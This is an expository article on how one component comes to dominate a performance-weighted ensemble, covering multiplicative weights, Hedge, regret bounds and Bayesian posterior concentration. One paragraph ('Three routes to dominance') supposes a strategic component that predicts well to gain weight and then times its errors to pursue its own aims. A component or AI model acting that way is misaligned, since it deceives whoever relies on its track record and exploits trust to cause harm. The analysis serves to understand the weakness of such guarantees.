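# How One Component Can Take Control of a Performance-Weighted Ensemble

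## How an ensemble turns past performance into influence

An ensemble is a prediction system that combines the forecasts of several components into one. The components can be human forecasters, statistical models, hypotheses about how some process works, or parts of a neural network. Many ensembles weight each component by its record, so components that have predicted well count for more in the next forecast. Researchers in game theory, machine learning and operations research repeatedly discovered versions of this idea independently (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012, *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*).

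Weighting components by past performance often improves forecasts. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) tested many ways of combining US COVID-19 forecasts. During development, the versions that selected or weighted forecasters by past scores did better than an equally weighted mean or median. But the same mechanism can keep concentrating influence until one component alone determines the output. How easily that happens depends on how the ensemble scores its components, how sharply the weights react to the scores and, less obviously, how the ensemble turns weights into an output.

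### One round of prediction

*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues) uses rain as its example. Each morning, several experts (the field's word for components, which need not have any expertise) give a probability of rain, and the ensemble combines these into its own. In the evening, once it is known whether it rained, the experts and the ensemble each receive a loss, which is a penalty for their prediction. The ensemble adjusts its weights, and the process repeats the next morning. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) assumes nothing about where the outcomes come from, so its results hold for any sequence of wet and dry days, including the worst one.

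A component's weight is its share of influence on the combined output. Weights are never negative, and after normalising they sum to one. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, describe a gambler who splits a fixed stake among his friends according to how well each has done at the races. A friend with a weight of 0.4 bets forty cents of every dollar the gambler stakes.

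Two kinds of loss matter here. Absolute loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. A forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1 if it rains and 0.9 if it doesn't, and the loss can never exceed 1. Logarithmic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast has a logarithmic loss of about 0.11 if it rains and 2.30 if it doesn't. Logarithmic loss has no upper limit. A forecast of 0.999 has a loss of 6.91 if it doesn't rain, and a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of zero has an infinite loss.

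### The update rule

Write *w* for a component's weight and ℓ for its loss in the round just finished. The exponential update is

new *w* ∝ old *w* × e^(−ηℓ)

where ∝ means "proportional to": the ensemble multiplies every weight by its own factor and then rescales so that the total is one again. The number η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets how strongly losses change weights. When a loss is simply 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, an error multiplies the weight by β = e^(−η), the penalty factor. With β = 1/2, each error halves a component's weight before rescaling.

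The rule is easier to reason about in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two weights. The rescaling cancels out of the ratio, which leaves only addition:

new log-odds of *i* over *j* = old log-odds + η × (loss of *j* − loss of *i*)

After any number of rounds, then, the log-odds equal their starting value plus η times the gap in total loss. If β is 1/2, a component that has made ten fewer errors than a rival of equal starting weight outweighs it by 1,024 to 1. The order of the errors makes no difference. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this additivity to store the whole history of such an ensemble in one vector of log-weights. The softmax function recovers the weights by exponentiating and normalising those numbers. Routers in mixture-of-experts networks apply the same function to their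 scores.

The update rule varies between papers. Littlestone and Warmuth's basic algorithm changes the weights only after rounds in which the ensemble itself was wrong, though their bounds also cover updating every round. Arora and colleagues mostly use the factor 1 − ηℓ, which is close to e^(−ηℓ) when η is small. Anand and colleagues raise the weights of experts that were right instead of lowering the others, which is equivalent after rescaling.

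Setting β to zero is more drastic, since a single error then removes a component permanently. This works well if one component never errs. Har-Peled (2022) points out in *Multiplicative Weight Update* that if every component errs occasionally, none will remain.

### Bayes' rule as a special case

Statisticians reached the same rule from another direction. Suppose each component is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to outcomes. Its weight before the data come in is its prior, and its weight after taking the data into account is its posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, and a number is always e raised to its own logarithm, so

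posterior ∝ prior × P(outcome)

= prior × e^(−1 × [−ln P(outcome)])

The quantity in square brackets is the logarithmic loss, and the learning rate in front of it is 1. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski, 2018) states the identity in this form. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) works in the opposite direction, starting from the Bayesian mixture and replacing its logarithmic loss with an arbitrary one.

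Bayesian updating and Littlestone and Warmuth's algorithm use the same algebra, but their weights mean different things. A posterior of 0.9 is a degree of belief that this hypothesis, out of those in the mixture, matches the process generating the data, whereas a weight of 0.9 in the algorithm only summarises the component's past performance. The type of loss also affects how much weight a component can lose in one round. With absolute loss, a round can at worst multiply a component's weight relative to a rival's by β. With logarithmic loss there is no limit, and a hypothesis that gave zero probability to what then happened permanently loses all its weight.

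### What share gives control

A component controls the ensemble when the output follows its prediction whatever the others predict. Mathematicians who study voting call such a member a dictator. *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing* defines a dictator as a voter whose choice is always the group's choice, unless that voter abstains. How a component can gain control depends on how the ensemble combines its components, and there are four common ways to combine them.

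In a **weighted vote**, each component backs one option, and the option with more total weight wins. *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015) gives the usual rule, that the winning side holds more than half the sum of the weights. A component with more than half the weight therefore controls the outcome. One with half or less has no guaranteed control, although a component with 0.4 can still decide the vote when the others split. Some systems use a different quota. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) defines the vote for a general quota, then sets it to half the number of experts in its experiments. If an option needs two thirds of the weight to win, a component needs two thirds to guarantee control.

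In a **weighted average**, a component's control grows gradually with its weight. The combined probability always stays within 1 − *w* of the forecast from a component with weight *w*, so if that weight is 0.9, the others can move the output by at most 0.1. Exact control requires all the weight. But people usually act on a probability by comparing it with a threshold, and a component can then force a decision by itself once its weight passes a certain point. Suppose a town evacuates when the combined probability of a flood exceeds 10%. A component with a weight of 0.11 can trigger the evacuation alone by forecasting a certain flood. It would need a weight of 0.9 to prevent an evacuation alone by forecasting zero while all the others forecast certainty. The two required weights are equal only when the threshold is one half, as in a majority vote.

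**Sampling** means drawing one component at random, with probability equal to its weight, and following it for that round. Any component with a positive weight can control some rounds, but only one with all the weight controls every round. For example, a component with a weight of 0.05 determines the result in about one round in twenty, even if all the other components would give a different result.

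The last option is to **use only the top component**. The leader then needs only a larger share than any other component, which could be barely over 1% in an ensemble of a hundred near-equals. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) shows that the exponential update becomes this method as η goes to infinity. The method does well on steady data but fails badly in the paper's two-expert example, where the first expert's losses run ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the second's run 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. From the second round onward, whichever expert is leading is wrong in that round, so the ensemble loses every time, while each expert on its own loses only about half the time.

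So the same weights can give a component total control under one rule and modest influence under another. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues criticize the vote for a related reason. To minimize expected errors, a Bayesian should predict rain exactly when the averaged probability passes one half, but they note that this sudden jump performs poorly in the worst case. Their own algorithm moves gradually from one prediction to the other.

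### The effective number of components

An ensemble may list fifty components and depend on two. The usual way to measure this is the effective number of components:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The effective number equals the full count *N* when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single component holds all the weight. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) studies the formula as a way of judging weighted samples and gives it a concrete meaning. If we repeatedly draw pairs of components at random, with replacement and according to their weights, the effective number is how many pairs we should expect to draw until both members of a pair are the same component. The paper also discusses a cruder measure, 1 divided by the largest weight. This measure is more direct for a weighted vote, because it drops below 2 exactly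 when one component has control.

The effective number settles whether one component holds more than half the weight only when it is below 2 or at least 4. If it is below 2, some weight must exceed one half. If it is 4 or more, none does, because a weight above one half would alone add more than a quarter to the sum of squared weights. Between 2 and 4, either is possible. Weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give an effective number of 2.9 with no component in control, while one weight of 0.6 and forty weights of 0.01 give 2.7 with the largest component in control.

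Both measures also ignore whether components agree with each other. Martino and Elvira warn of the equivalent problem for samples, which is that formulas of this type use only the weights and ignore where the samples lie. In an ensemble, two components with a weight of 0.3 each that always make the same prediction count the same in a vote as one component with a weight of 0.6.

### Three experts over five rounds

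Experts A, B and C start with equal weights and predict rain or no rain. A weighted vote combines their predictions, with β = 1/2. C is wrong in round 1, B in round 2, C in round 3, B and C in round 4, and A in round 5.

| After round | Wrong | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Effective number | Ensemble's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.00 | – |
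| 1 | C | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 2.78 | right |
| 2 | B | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 2.67 | right |
| 3 | C | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 2.33 | right |
| 4 | B, C | 0.727 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 1.75 | right |
| 5 | A | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 2.33 | wrong |

Expert A gains control after the third round because it has made one error fewer than B and two fewer than C. Under the top-component rule, A would have gained control a round earlier. This control helps in round 4, when B and C are wrong and would have won a simple majority vote. In round 5, A is wrong, but it carries 0.727 of the weight and outvotes B and C, who are right. Averaging would have softened that mistake to a 73% forecast of rain on a dry day, and sampling would have made the mistake with probability 0.727.

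In the last row, A still has a weight of 0.571 after its error, so the ensemble will follow A again if A errs in round 6. A's weight falls to 0.4 only after that second error, assuming B and C are right.

These weights also have an exact Bayesian interpretation. Suppose each expert is a hypothesis that gives probability 2/3 to the outcome it predicts and 1/3 to the other. An error then halves that expert's posterior relative to the posterior of an expert that was correct, just as β = 1/2 does, so the table lists the experts' posteriors. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe the general version, in which β corresponds to a belief that noise flips each expert's prediction with probability β/(1 + β).

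### Three routes to dominance

Expert A got its majority of the weight by being right more often than the others. In most ensembles, this is how the method is meant to work. It can still be a problem if Expert A's record was short or conditions have changed since.

Dominance can also reinforce itself in systems that train, or even score, only the components they use. This can't happen in the five rounds above, because every expert is scored every round and its weight doesn't affect its skill. But suppose two networks start out equally good and one happens to receive more of the early inputs. It learns from them, predicts better, and so receives more of the later inputs, while the other gets too little training to catch up. By the end the first network really is more accurate, but it became so because it was used more early on.

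Both of these are ordinary dominance, which requires no intent. In strategic dominance, a component with its own aims predicts well to gain weight, then uses that weight to pursue those aims. The standard theory allows for this. Freund and Schapire let the losses in each round depend on the weights the ensemble has just chosen, and Arora and colleagues likewise let events depend on the current weights, so a component can track its own influence and time its errors accordingly. The theory limits only total loss. A wrong forecast in round 5 halves A's weight whether the day brought drizzle or a burst dam, and the table would be the same whether A was an honest expert having a bad day or had been waiting for that round.

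## Multiplicative weights: how fast one expert takes over

People use the rule that gave expert A its majority mainly because it guarantees a limit on regret, which is the ensemble's total loss minus the total loss of its best single expert. This guarantee also explains why one expert so often ends up with nearly all the weight. If one expert stays better than the rest, an ensemble can keep its regret low only by shifting its weight to that expert.

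### From halving to Hedge

The earliest version, the Halving Algorithm, sets β to zero. Littlestone and Warmuth trace it to work from 1972. It takes a majority vote among the experts that have never been wrong. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts were wrong too, and they drop out. If one of 100 experts never errs, the ensemble makes at most six errors.

If β is 1/2 instead, and the best of *n* experts makes *m* errors, the weighted vote makes at most about 2.4 × (*m* + log₂ *n*) errors. The factor is above 2 because the vote can be wrong repeatedly with almost half the weight on the right answer each time. Sampling one expert avoids this problem, and Har-Peled's limit on the expected errors from sampling is half his limit for voting.

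Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) gave a more general method that covers both this algorithm and Bayes' rule. Freund and Schapire then removed the requirement that experts make predictions. Their algorithm, Hedge, needs only a loss between 0 and 1 for each expert in each round, and its own loss is the weighted average of those losses. The names are now used loosely, and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats Hedge, exponential weights and weighted majority as one algorithm.

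### Deriving the guarantee

The proof tracks the sum of all the weights. Each of *n* experts starts with a weight of 1, and this calculation omits the usual rescaling. After *T* rounds, an expert with total loss *L* has a weight of e^(−η*L*). Let *B* be the best expert's total loss and *E* the ensemble's.

A sum of positive numbers is at least as large as any one of them, so

sum of weights ≥ e^(−η*B*)

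The sum also has an upper limit, which falls as the ensemble's losses grow. The ensemble does badly only when experts with a lot of weight do badly, and then their weights shrink. Suppose the ensemble's loss in some round is ℓ. If every expert had that same loss, the sum would shrink by a factor of exactly e^(−ηℓ). If their losses differ, it shrinks by less, but Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, shows that the factor is never more than e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). Multiplying these factors over *T* rounds gives

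sum of weights ≤ *n* × e^(−η*E* + η²*T*/8)

The lower limit can't exceed the upper one. Taking logarithms and dividing by η leaves the guarantee:

*E* − *B* ≤ (ln *n*)/η + η*T*/8

This is the proof in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the standard textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. They show that it also applies to an averaged forecast whenever the loss function is convex, as absolute loss is, because the averaged forecast's loss is then at most the average of the individual forecasts' losses.

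A larger η reduces the first term, which accounts for the loss incurred while finding the best expert, but increases the second, which accounts for overreacting to individual rounds. The limit on regret is lowest when the two terms are equal, at η = √(8 ln *n*/*T*), where it is √((*T*/2) ln *n*). For 100 experts and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.19 and regret is at most 48. With 10,000 experts, the limit would rise only to 68.

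### The takeover

Now suppose one expert is better than each of the others by Δ per round. Its log-odds over any rival grow by ηΔ each round, so after *t* rounds its share of the weight is

share = 1 ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × e^(−ηΔ*t*))

The share passes one half when e^(ηΔ*t*) reaches *n* − 1, which takes

*t* = ln(*n* − 1) ÷ (ηΔ) rounds

Suppose that η = 0.5 and that, of 100 experts, the leader errs in 10% of rounds and the other 99 each err in 20%. Then Δ is 0.1, and the leader has 9% of the weight at round 46, half after about 92 rounds and 99% after about 184. Anyone watching the weights would see little change at first and then a rapid shift to the leader.

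A larger ensemble offers little protection. Increasing the number of experts from 100 to 10,000 would only double the takeover time, to about 184 rounds, because the time grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals. Halving the gap would also double the time.

These times assume that losses build up at a steady rate. If the experts err randomly and independently, some of the 99 rivals get lucky and keep their weight for longer, so a typical takeover comes nearer to round 130, and individual runs vary by dozens of rounds. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018) analyse this random case in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*. They describe a first phase, lasting on the order of ln *n*/Δ² rounds, in which noise dominates, after which the best expert pulls away and the others' combined weight falls below one half.

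### Why the guarantee needs concentration

Mourtada and Gaïffas's proof that regret stays low uses the takeover as a step, because Hedge's excess loss shrinks as the leader gains weight. If the leader has a share *p* of the weight and every other expert is worse by Δ, Hedge loses (1 − *p*) × Δ more than the leader in that round. In the example, these excess losses total about 9.2 errors over the ensemble's whole run. About 7.8 come before the leader has half the weight, another 1.4 before it reaches 99%, and almost none later.

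If an operator always kept 10% of the weight on the rivals, Hedge would lose an extra 0.01 per round. That adds up to 1,000 extra errors over 100,000 rounds, when the guarantee for a well-chosen η allows only 480. Any fixed reserve, however small, keeps the average regret from going to zero if the leader stays better. An averaged forecast can sometimes do better than this calculation suggests, because the rivals' errors may cancel out, but the guarantee can't rely on that.

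When several experts are equally good, however, the ensemble has to concentrate on the group but needn't favour any one member. Littlestone and Warmuth prove that if *k* experts in the pool do well, the limit depends on log(*n*/*k*) instead of log *n*.

### The price of a long record

Littlestone and Warmuth point out that keeping β above zero makes every change of weight reversible, but the reversal can take a long time. After 1,000 rounds, the leader in the example has made 100 fewer errors than each rival. Its log-odds over each rival are then 50, and all 99 rivals together have less than a billionth of a billionth of the weight.

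Suppose the leader now starts to err in every round, while the rivals still err in 20% of rounds. Its lead shrinks by an average of 0.8 errors per round, so its log-odds fall by 0.4 per round. It loses its majority when the log-odds have dropped from 50 to ln 99, or about 4.6, which takes about 114 rounds. A weighted vote is wrong in all of those rounds, while each rival is wrong in about 23.

In general, an expert that was better by Δ for *T* rounds and then becomes worse by δ keeps its majority for

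Δ*T*/δ − ln(*n* − 1) ÷ (ηδ) more rounds

The first term grows with the length of the record. In this example, every eight good rounds let the leader keep control through about one more bad round, and after 10,000 good rounds it would keep control through about 1,240 bad ones.

Regret hardly reflects any of this, because it compares the ensemble with the best expert, and the leader is still the best expert on the full record. When it loses its majority, it has made 214 errors in total, while each rival has made about 223. The ensemble made every mistake the leader made as it went wrong, so those mistakes count equally for both. Under Hedge, the regret at that moment is about 8, slightly lower than before the leader went wrong, and the guaranteed upper bound is 79.

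*Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) concludes that this kind of regret is meaningful only when a single expert does well throughout. Methods such as Fixed Share try to match a different benchmark, a sequence of experts that may switch a few times.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits only a total, so it doesn't limit how losses cluster or how bad any one round can be. With 100 experts and a well-chosen η, it allows a regret of 48 over 1,000 rounds, or 4.8% of rounds, and about 1,517 over a million, or 0.15%. Average regret falls, but the permitted number of extra errors grows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that the standard of shrinking average regret implicitly assumes catastrophe is impossible, since an average can go to zero however severe the individual mistakes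 are. They propose to judge a system by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so that later rounds can't make up for a disastrous one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) finds that nearly all work on sequential decisions assumes every error is recoverable.

The guarantee also assumes that the recorded loss equals the harm. The proof requires losses between 0 and 1. If they can be as high as *M*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's limit includes a term of *M* ln *n*, which they show no method can avoid. An operator who knows that some errors are a thousand times worse than others could divide every loss by a thousand to fit the proof, but the takeover in the example would then need about 92,000 rounds of ordinary errors. Scoring all errors alike keeps learning fast, but the guarantee then covers only the number of errors.

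The proof allows the losses to depend on what the ensemble does, but the meaning of regret then changes. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe an opponent that sets losses based only on the learner's first action. If the learner picks one particular action in round 1, every action has a loss of 1 in every later round. Otherwise, all losses are zero. A learner that picks the bad action has zero regret, because no other action would have done better in the later rounds, even though a different first action would have avoided all the losses. They define policy regret, which compares the learner's losses with those it would have had if it had behaved differently from the start, and prove that no learner that sees only its own losses can keep policy regret low against every such opponent.

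An expert may predict differently once it has a majority of the weight. Ordinary regret takes the losses that occurred as fixed, so it can't be used to show that the expert would have stayed accurate with less weight. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also calls ordinary regret inadequate for opponents that adapt. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, 2020) concludes that plain multiplicative weights can't resist an expert that chooses when to lie.

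### What the learning rate changes

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues explain that a small β (a large η) cuts the weights of poor predictors quickly, while a β near 1 lets a wider range of experts keep their influence for longer. The table applies this to the same 100 experts. "Lead needed" is how many fewer errors than each rival an expert must have made to hold a majority of the weight, if the rivals have all made the same number of errors.

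| η | Lead needed | Rounds to half the weight | Rounds in control after turning bad at round 1,000 | Limit on regret over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92 | 919 | 10 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 460 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.19 | 25 | 242 | 95 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 92 | 114 | 72 |
| 2 | 3 | 23 | 122 | 252 |

An expert takes control more easily when the learning rate is high. At η = 2, it needs to be only three errors ahead, which could easily be luck. At η = 0.05, it needs to be 92 ahead, and if it turns bad after 1,000 rounds, it keeps its majority for only about ten more. But that ensemble fails to use its best expert for most of the first 1,000 rounds. The protection from a low learning rate is also temporary. After 10,000 good rounds, the leader would keep control for about 1,135 bad ones even at η = 0.05, not far short of the figure for η = 0.5. The learning rate scales the rise and fall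 of an expert's weight alike, so it has little effect on how long the fall takes once the record is long.

Luck can give one expert most of the weight even when no expert is better than another. If two experts each err independently in 10% of rounds, their error counts will typically differ by about 13 after 1,000 rounds. With η at 0.5, one of the two will then have more than 90% of the weight about three times in four. With η at 0.05, that happens about one time in a thousand. A lopsided set of weights is therefore weak evidence of a difference in skill unless we also know the learning rate.

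One compromise is to lower η as the rounds go by. Mourtada and Gaïffas study η = 2√(ln *n*/*t*) in round *t*, applied to the whole record so far. The lead needed for control then grows with the square root of the number of rounds. They prove that this schedule keeps regret within √(*T* ln *n*) in the worst case, and below the constant (4 ln *n* + 25)/Δ when one expert is consistently better. A fixed rate tuned to a long horizon doesn't keep regret below that constant, because it shifts weight to the better expert too slowly. An ensemble tuned for a million rounds would need about 7,600 to give the leader half the weight. On the falling schedule, the leader would take over after about 115 rounds and, if it turned bad after 1,000, keep control for about 81 more.

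The older way to handle an unknown horizon is the doubling trick, which restarts the algorithm with a lower η after periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Its regret bound is about 3.4 times the bound for the ideal fixed rate. Each restart erases every expert's record, so a leading expert that began performing badly after round 1,000 would lose control at the next restart, about 24 rounds later. The ensemble would then have to relearn the weights from scratch.

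## Bayesian mixtures: when the posterior settles on one model

Because Bayes' rule fixes η at 1, a Bayesian mixture has no learning rate that an operator can lower. The speed of a takeover depends only on the hypotheses, their priors and the process that generates the data. If one of the hypotheses is true, a statistician wants it to take over. But one hypothesis usually takes over even when all of them are false, and the choice of which one is sometimes due to chance alone.

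### How fast the evidence accumulates

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones. If an outcome *x* has true probability *g*(*x*) and the model gives it *f*(*x*), the divergence is

D(*g*, *f*) = sum over all outcomes of *g*(*x*) × ln(*g*(*x*)/*f*(*x*))

A model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is its average logarithmic loss per observation minus that of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. It is zero for a perfect model and positive for any other. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

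Each observation changes the log-odds between two models by the difference in their losses, so on average the log-odds of model 1 over model 2 grow by

D(*g*, *f*₂) − D(*g*, *f*₁) nats per observation

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that assigns heads a probability of 0.6 has a divergence of zero, and one that assigns it 0.5 has a divergence of 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020 nats per flip. From even odds, the true model needs about 228 flips to reach odds of 99 to 1, or log-odds of 4.6. If its prior were only one in a thousand, it would need about 343 more. Smaller biases take much longer to detect. If the coin landed heads 51% of the time, reaching 99 to 1 from even odds would take about 23,000 flips.

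These are averages, and individual runs vary a lot. Each head adds 0.18 to the log-odds and each tail subtracts 0.22. The fair-coin model is still ahead in about 6% of runs after 228 flips, and in fewer than 0.1% after 1,000.

A long record protects the leader here, as it did under multiplicative weights. After 10,000 flips, the true model leads by about 201 nats. If a fair coin then replaced the original, that model would keep its majority for about 9,900 more flips. A leader can lose its lead faster only by making an extreme forecast, since logarithmic loss has no upper limit.

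### When one hypothesis is true

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under very general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis with probability 1 as the data grow. The conditions are that the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior, that the observations are independent draws from that hypothesis, and that no two hypotheses assign the same probability to every event. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof.

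Critics object that this guarantee holds only on a set of hypotheses with prior probability 1. For example, a prior that puts all its weight on a single point satisfies the theorem but fails everywhere else. The objection matters little for a finite or countable list, because every hypothesis with a positive prior must belong to that set. But Miller concedes that with infinitely many parameters, the set of hypotheses where the guarantee fails can be very large, even for a prior that seems well chosen.

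The hypotheses must also make different predictions for the posterior to settle on one of them. If two hypotheses always make the same predictions, the ratio of their posterior weights stays equal to the ratio of their priors. The ratio between a false hypothesis and the true one also stays constant for as long as their predictions match.

Doob's theorem doesn't say how much the mixture loses along the way. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a limit that doesn't even require independent observations. The probability that a mixture gives to a whole sequence of outcomes is a sum, with one term for each hypothesis: its prior times the probability it gave to that sequence. No term is negative, so if the true hypothesis has prior *w*,

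mixture's probability ≥ *w* × true hypothesis's probability

Taking logarithms and changing the signs gives

mixture's total log loss ≤ true hypothesis's total log loss + ln(1/*w*)

The excess is summed over all rounds, however many there are. It is at most 6.9 nats with a prior of one in a thousand, and 13.8 with a prior of one in a million. Hedge's guarantee, by contrast, grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The derivation doesn't assume that the hypothesis is true, so the same limit holds against any hypothesis in the mixture, on any sequence. If the hypothesis is true, the mixture's forecasts also converge to the real probabilities.

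The limit changes if the mixture covers a continuous range of hypotheses, such as every possible bias of a coin, because no single bias then has a positive prior probability. Hutter shows that the expected excess in this case grows only logarithmically with the number of observations. For one unknown parameter, each tenfold increase in data adds about 1.2 nats.

People often care about decisions more than probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, use the example of a cancer test, where missing a cancer counts as a loss of 1 and treating a healthy patient as a loss of 0.01. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the mixture always picks the decision with the lowest expected loss, the square root of its total expected loss exceeds the square root of the true hypothesis's total by at most √(2 ln(1/*w*)), where *w* is the true hypothesis's prior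 weight. With a prior weight of one in a thousand and a true hypothesis that never errs, the mixture's total is at most 13.8, which would allow 13 missed cancers or about 1,380 needless treatments. If the true hypothesis has a total expected loss of 10,000, the mixture's is at most about 10,757.

Including the true hypothesis also makes it unlikely that a false one will gain a large lead by chance. The probability of the data under a false hypothesis, divided by their probability under the true one, averages at most 1 over datasets generated by the true hypothesis. If the two hypotheses have equal prior probabilities, this ratio is the posterior odds in favor of the false one. After any fixed number of observations, the false hypothesis therefore has at most a 1 in 99 chance of being ahead by 99 to 1 or more.

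### When no hypothesis is true

Real models are almost always simplifications, so the true process is usually missing from the mixture, a situation statisticians call misspecification. The log-odds then drift toward the model with the smallest divergence from that process.

Suppose the coin still lands heads 60% of the time, but the only two models assign heads probabilities of 50% and 80%. Their divergences from the true distribution are 0.020 and 0.105 nats, so the fair-coin model gains about 0.085 nats per flip over its rival and reaches odds of 99 to 1 after about 54 flips. The true model took 228 flips to reach those odds against the fair-coin model. A fast takeover therefore shows that the rivals are bad, but is no evidence that the winner is true.

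The mixture then keeps forecasting 50%, and its total log loss over 10,000 flips is about 201 nats higher than that of a forecast using the real bias. The ln(1/*w*) limit still holds, but only relative to the two models in the mixture.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied the general case and showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set he called the asymptotic carrier. This set can contain several points, and he gave an example in which the posterior never settles on any one of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that the posterior also concentrates near the points of smallest divergence in models with infinitely many parameters, again under conditions.

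Those conditions can fail in ordinary problems. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) took data whose noise level varied and fitted standard linear regressions, which assume that it is constant. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse models with more parameters. They trace this to what they call hypercompression, in which the posterior favours distributions that are individually far from the truth but whose average predicts well.

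### Winning by chance

If two wrong models are equally far from the truth, the log-odds have no drift, but one model can still get nearly all the weight by chance, as could happen with two equally good experts. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, take a fair coin and two models that put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. Each head moves the log-odds by 0.405 toward the second model, and each tail moves them back by the same amount. The posterior therefore depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, and it stays between 1% and 99% only if the two counts differ by 11 or less.

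In a long run of flips, the difference between heads and tails is usually much larger than that. After 1,000 flips, one model has more than 99% of the weight in 73% of runs. This rises to 91% of runs after 10,000 flips and 99% after a million. The average difference after 10,000 flips is about 80, which gives odds of roughly a hundred trillion to one. Each model ends up with most of the weight in half of the runs, even though the data contain no evidence for either.

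Even when one model is better, the posterior can take a long time to settle on it reliably. If the models' probabilities of heads are 0.42 and 0.6, the first is closer to the truth and will eventually get nearly all the weight. But Yang and Zhu find that after 1,000 flips, the worse model has more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of runs. It has that much weight in more than 1% of runs at every length from 36 to 11,611 flips.

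They also find that these reversals happen only when the two models are wrong in opposite directions. If the models predict 0.4 and 0.42, the better one dominates without reversals. This is because the better model gains the same 0.0074 nats per flip on average in both pairs, but the random variation per flip is about nine times larger when the models lie on opposite sides of the truth.

The first Bayesian analysis of evolutionary trees gave a reasonable tree for five ape species a posterior of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA sites, but later studies often gave conflicting trees almost complete certainty. Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why. In one of their simulations, the true tree was among the candidates, but the model of how DNA changes was slightly wrong. Wrong trees received more than 99% of the weight in 3.8% of datasets with 1,000 sites and in 16.6% with 10,000. The true tree would win with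 enough data, but over this range more data made serious mistakes more common.

The problem is milder when the models make nearly the same forecasts. Suppose a balance has no bias, but one model allows only negative bias and the other only positive bias. If both models describe the measurement noise correctly, the posterior probability of either one is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, however large the dataset. But each model's estimate of the bias shrinks toward zero, so their forecasts become nearly identical and the weights hardly affect the combined forecast.

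One defence of Bayes' rule blames the user for leaving out the true model. Adding a fair-coin model does solve the coin problem. Yang and Zhu reply that biologists have spent three decades building elaborate models, and that a method of inference shouldn't be so sensitive to the errors that remain in them.

Another remedy is to replace the short list of models with a continuous range. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), a blog post, points out that statisticians are usually happy with ordinary Bayesian inference for continuous parameters, even though any discrete set of models can be embedded in a continuous space. If the coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1, 10,000 flips correctly concentrate the posterior near 0.5. A commenter on the post recommends bagging, which averages the posteriors from many resampled copies of the data. Yang and Zhu consider a related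 resampling method, the bootstrap. In large samples of the coin problem, the bootstrap's support for each model is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across datasets, so one of the models gets more than 99% in only about 2% of them.

A fixed learning rate below 1 would only delay the problem. A falling rate, like the one Mourtada and Gaïffas study, would keep the log-odds from growing.

### Selecting a model or combining several

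Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, argues that Bayesian averaging is "soft model selection" rather than a way to combine models, even though it forecasts with a weighted average. Bayes' rule assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and the weights are spread out only while there are too few data to tell which one.

His example has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and each circle is a hypothesis about which points belong. An equal vote among the three classifies every point correctly. Bayesian averaging instead shifts its weight to the topmost circle, which fits the data very slightly better, and becomes less accurate as the training set grows.

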